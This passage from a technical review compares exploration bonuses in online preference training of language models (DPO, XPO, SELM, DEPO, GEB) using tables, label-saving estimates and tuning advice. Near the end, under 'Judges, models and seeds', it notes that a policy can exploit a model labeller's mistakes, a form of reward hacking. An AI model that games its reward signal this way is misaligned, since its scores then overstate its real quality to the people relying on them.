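| Win rate, held-out training prompts | 72.5 ± 0.66 | 72.9 ± 0.57 | 73.2 ± 0.54 | 74.1 ± 0.53 |
| Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | 91.2 ± 0.47 | 91.6 ± 0.35 | 92.4 ± 0.67 | 92.8 ± 0.39 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 36.14 ± 0.57 | 38.23 ± 0.68 | 40.13 ± 0.71 | 41.56 ± 0.60 |
| MT-Bench | 8.29 ± 0.34 | 8.21 ± 0.41 | 8.38 ± 0.38 | 8.45 ± 0.36 |
| GSM8K | 77.38 ± 0.62 | 78.41 ± 0.46 | 77.63 ± 0.49 | 78.39 ± 0.42 |
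| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.08 ± 0.38 | 63.12 ± 0.62 | 63.18 ± 0.41 | 63.23 ± 0.40 |

The 5.4-point lead on AlpacaEval is the largest for an exploration bonus in any of these chat tests. When the labeller judges the responses, DEPO leads DPO by 1.6 points. DEPO's range overlaps with SE-POPO's in most rows, and all four methods are indistinguishable on MT-Bench and MMLU.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues don't say what the ranges mean or how many runs they cover. The ranges seem to understate the variation, because the default version of DEPO has an average reward of 0.66 ± 0.21 on the AlpacaEval prompts in the main comparison but 0.21 in a separate test of samplers. The practical objective also makes the measured uncertainty almost irrelevant, so it is hard to attribute DEPO's lead over SE-POPO to that measurement.

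XPO beats DPO on AlpacaEval by 2.1 points here and by 2.0 in Xie and colleagues' experiment, so the result recurred with a different group and labeller. The choice of labeller and training details mattered far more than the bonus. Three rounds of plain DPO, apparently from the same starting model, reached 25.72 in Li, Oh and Li's runs, 27.33 in Xie and colleagues' and 36.14 here. A developer could therefore gain more by improving a weak baseline than by adding a bonus to it.

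### Reading the curves as labels saved

Every round within a test uses about the same number of labels, so the scores after each round give a rough estimate of how many labels the bonus saves. The next table shows when the method with the bonus first reached DPO's best score in each test, estimated by linear interpolation between rounds. The two right-hand columns show that method's lead over DPO in points.

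| Test | Best DPO score | DPO rounds | Rounds with bonus | Change in labels | Lead, round 1 | Lead, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELM, Zephyr | 22.19 | 3 | 2.15 | −28% | −0.01 | +2.06 |
| SELM, Llama-3 | 33.91 | 2 | 2.33 | +17% | +0.20 | +1.50 |
| XPO, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 27.33 | 3 | 2.57 | −14% | −1.13 | +2.02 |
| XPO, Arena-Hard | 24.9 | 3 | 2.43 | −19% | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| DEPO, held-out training prompts | 72.5 | 3 | 2.69 | −10% | +0.2 | +1.6 |
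| DEPO, AlpacaEval prompts | 91.2 | 3 | 2.52 | −16% | +2.1 | +1.6 |

The bonus appeared to save between 10% and 28% of the labels in five cases and to require 17% more in one. None of these numbers is reliable by itself, because each curve has only three measurements, too few to show exactly where it crosses the target. The 28% saving with Zephyr depends on a target of 22.19. With a target of 22.12, which DPO had already reached after two rounds, SELM would have needed 6% more labels than DPO.

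After the first round, DEPO was already 2.1 points ahead of DPO on the AlpacaEval prompts. Better exploration can't explain this lead, because both methods' comparisons had so far come from the same starting model. The lead then shrank to 1.6 points. For XPO and SELM, most or all of the lead appeared in later rounds, as the theory predicts.

Even on the most favourable reading, the saving is far from the exponential one that theory allows when beta is small and good responses are extremely rare. The benchmark prompts are mostly requests for ordinary help, for which sampling often finds a good response. Xie and colleagues used a beta of 0.1, which lies outside the range of their worst case. DEPO's runs used 0.03, and a test with beta at 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01 produced win rates of 92.3, 92.8 and 92.1 on the AlpacaEval prompts. But that test has no DPO baseline at 0.1 or 0.01, so it can't check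 the prediction that most needs checking, that the advantage of exploring grows as beta falls.

### Problems with rare correct answers

Li, Oh and Li ran a test closer to the case that motivates exploration. They started with about 17,000 mathematics problems and removed those that the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved within two attempts, which left about 12,000. An automatic checker labelled the responses, and each training pair contained a correct solution and an incorrect one.

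They measured pass@16, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 attempts is correct.

| Problem set | DPO | GEB, $-\pi$ | GEB, $1/\pi$ | GEB, $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.80 | 92.80 | 93.00 | 92.80 |
| OlympiadBench | 57.78 | 64.59 | 65.78 | 64.59 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.23 | 28.23 | 29.48 | 29.38 |
| Average | 56.94 | 61.87 | 62.75 | 62.26 |

The gains of 4.9 to 5.8 points are two to four times as large as most of the chat results, and they don't depend on a model to judge the answers. Of the published comparisons discussed here, this one best supports the idea that a bonus helps most when good responses are uncommon. However, the competition set, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems, so the gain there amounts to between one and two problems.

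In this test, a correct solution can count as uncommon even if the model finds it fairly often. A problem that the model solves in half of its attempts has a 25% chance of passing the filter, and one that it solves in 30% of attempts has a 49% chance. The loop also needs a correct solution to form a pair, so a problem that the model can't solve provides no training signal, with or without a bonus, unless the model learns enough from other problems to solve it.

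Pass@16 also rewards variety, which single-attempt accuracy doesn't. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem in 10% of its attempts. The first scores 50% on both a single attempt and pass@16, and the second scores 10% and 81%. Pass@16 is a sensible measure of how often a training loop would find a solution worth reinforcing, but a user who reads one answer would prefer the first model. The table also omits Qwen2.5-7B itself, so it doesn't show whether the bonus uncovered new solutions or only preserved variety that DPO removed.

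Zhang, Tang and colleagues experimented on coding problems, starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The model wrote two programs for each problem, and they labelled the one that passed more tests as preferred. The scores are the percentages of held-out LiveCodeBench problems that the model solved in one attempt.

| Difficulty | Starting model | DPO | XPO | SE-POPO | DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
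| Easy | 56.1 | 57.6 | 58.4 | 58.2 | 62.5 |
| Medium | 3.8 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 18.8 |
| Hard | 6.9 | 8.7 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 9.7 |

XPO and SE-POPO improved on DPO by less than a point at every difficulty level. DEPO improved on it by 4.9 points on easy problems, 4.3 on medium ones and 1.0 on hard ones. A method that finds rare solutions should help most with hard problems, where correct programs are least common, but DEPO helped least there. The results also call for caution because the starting model scored lower on medium problems than on hard ones, and there are no error ranges.

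### Choosing the strength of the bonus

Ablations of SELM and DEPO, which varied one setting at a time, showed that a bonus can be too strong. With Zephyr, Zhang and colleagues found that SELM behaved much like plain DPO at $\alpha = 0.0001$ and became less effective at large values. DEPO performed best at $\alpha = \sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds in the theory.

| DEPO's $\alpha$ | Win rate, held-out training prompts | Average reward | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts |
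|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{T}/10$ | 72.2 | −3.89 | 90.2 |
| $\sqrt{T}/2$ | 73.5 | −2.33 | 91.4 |
| $\sqrt{T}$ | 74.1 | −1.94 | 92.8 |
| $2\sqrt{T}$ | 72.4 | −3.54 | 89.6 |
| No bonus (DPO) | 72.5 | −2.36 | 91.2 |

Doubling the best value left DEPO slightly behind DPO. The top row is odd because a very weak bonus should give nearly the same result as no bonus, yet its average reward is 1.5 lower than DPO's, a gap far larger than DPO's reported range of ±0.13. Either the runs vary much more than the reported ranges or they differed in some other respect, so the peak at $\sqrt{T}$ may partly be luck.

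Because the bonuses have different scales, Li, Oh and Li recommend monitoring the ratio of the bonus to the main loss. They found stable performance at ratios from one in a hundred to one in a million. Larger ratios interfered with learning from the labels, and smaller ones gave the same results as the baseline. The lower end of this range is surprising, because at beta 0.1, a $-\pi$ bonus worth a millionth of the initial loss has a gradient with respect to a response's log-probability about 1/70,000 the size of the DPO term's. Any gain at that strength probably has another cause, such as variation between runs.

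By the same calculation, the bonus may explain little of XPO's 2-point lead. Xie and colleagues used $\alpha = 10^{-5}$ in the first round, half of that in the second and zero in the third. At beta 0.1, the push from the bonus was initially about 5,000 times weaker than that from the DPO term. Relative to the DPO term, SELM's bonus was about as strong as XPO's or stronger at the setting where SELM behaved like plain DPO. However, the bonus matters relatively more as the margins grow.

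For a developer who wants to try a bonus, these results suggest a few precautions:

- Include $\alpha = 0$ in the search, and space the other values by factors of about three, since a factor of two can matter but the right order of magnitude is unknown.
- Compare gradients as well as loss values, because a bonus with a large value can have a weak push and the reverse.
- When changing beta, adjust $\alpha$ as well. Zhang, Tang and colleagues kept $\alpha\beta$ constant so that the push stayed comparable.
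- Reduce the bonus over the rounds and drop it in the last one, where it can no longer influence any new comparison. Xie and colleagues did this, and also clipped extreme log-ratios in the bonus to keep training stable.
- Choose $\alpha$ on different prompts from those used for the final result. Zhang and colleagues report SELM's sensitivity to $\alpha$ on AlpacaEval, which is also their main benchmark. If five settings are equally good and chance moves each score by 1.5 points, the best of the five will look about 1.7 points better than average.

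Tuning $\alpha$ also uses labels. Each value leads the policy to different responses, so each needs its own online run with fresh comparisons. One extra run doubles the number of comparisons, which outweighs a saving of 10% to 28%. With human labellers, a bonus therefore saves labels overall only if the developer can choose $\alpha$ with a cheap model judge or on a smaller model, and that value also works in the full run.

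### Where the second response should come from

The theories behind XPO and SE-POPO differ on whether the original reference model should supply the second response. Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested two versions of DEPO on the AlpacaEval prompts after three rounds. Drawing both responses from the current policy gave a win rate of 92.5 and an average reward of 0.21. Drawing one from the previous round's policy and one from the reference model gave 91.7 and −2.63.

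This supports using the current policy for both responses in ordinary chat training, which is also simpler. It isn't a clean test of XPO's sampler, because the mixed version's first response came from an older policy, so some of the loss may be due to delay. The prompts also probably had few good responses that the policy would miss by sampling, and XPO's theory needs the reference model for those cases.

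### Did the bonus make the responses more varied?

An effective bonus should change which comparisons the loop collects before it changes the win rate. Li, Oh and Li measured this with distinct-n, the number of different sequences of $n$ words divided by the total number of such sequences. For two-word sequences, the score was 0.2700 with DPO and between 0.2694 and 0.2738 with the GEB bonuses; for four-word sequences, it was 0.8418 with DPO and between 0.8420 and 0.8448 with GEB. The largest increase is under 2%, and the $-\pi$ bonus, which had the highest win rate on Mistral, slightly reduced variety for two-word and three-word sequences.

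Models trained with GEB also more often wrote responses to which the reference model assigns low probability. This shows that they moved away from the reference model, but a response can have low probability because it is long, oddly worded or wrong. Distinct-n has a similar weakness, since it counts two answers as varied when they express the same idea in different words. A better check would have a judge sort the responses to each prompt by their approach or final answer and count how many new categories appear in each round.

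Zhang, Tang and colleagues instead measured how widely the collected comparisons spread over the directions of their 512-number representation. They report that the effective number of directions was 73% of the total for DPO and 81% for DEPO, and that the ten strongest directions held 69% and 59% of the variation, respectively. These figures can't both be right under their own definitions, because if ten directions hold 69% of the variation, the effective number is at most 21, or 4% of 512. The table therefore doesn't establish that DEPO's comparisons spread more widely.

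### Judges, models and seeds

In all four sets of chat experiments, a model supplied the labels, and in most of them a model also judged the results. When the same model does both, as for DEPO's win rates, the score measures how well the policy learned to produce responses that model prefers. This is a fair measure of search, but it also rewards a policy for exploiting the labeller's mistakes. A policy given a bonus for unusual text may find more of those mistakes. AlpacaEval uses a different judge, and the checkers for mathematics and code avoid the problem almost entirely, so those results deserve more weight.

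The models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and three of the four groups took their chat prompts from UltraFeedback. Exploration also has little time to work in three rounds, because the bonus in each round affects the comparisons only in the next. A bonus in the third round affects only the finished model. An experiment with ten or twenty smaller rounds could use the same number of labels and would show much more clearly whether exploration saves comparisons.

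Having too few random seeds is the easiest weakness to fix when a model supplies the labels. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a test needs about nine runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 2 points.
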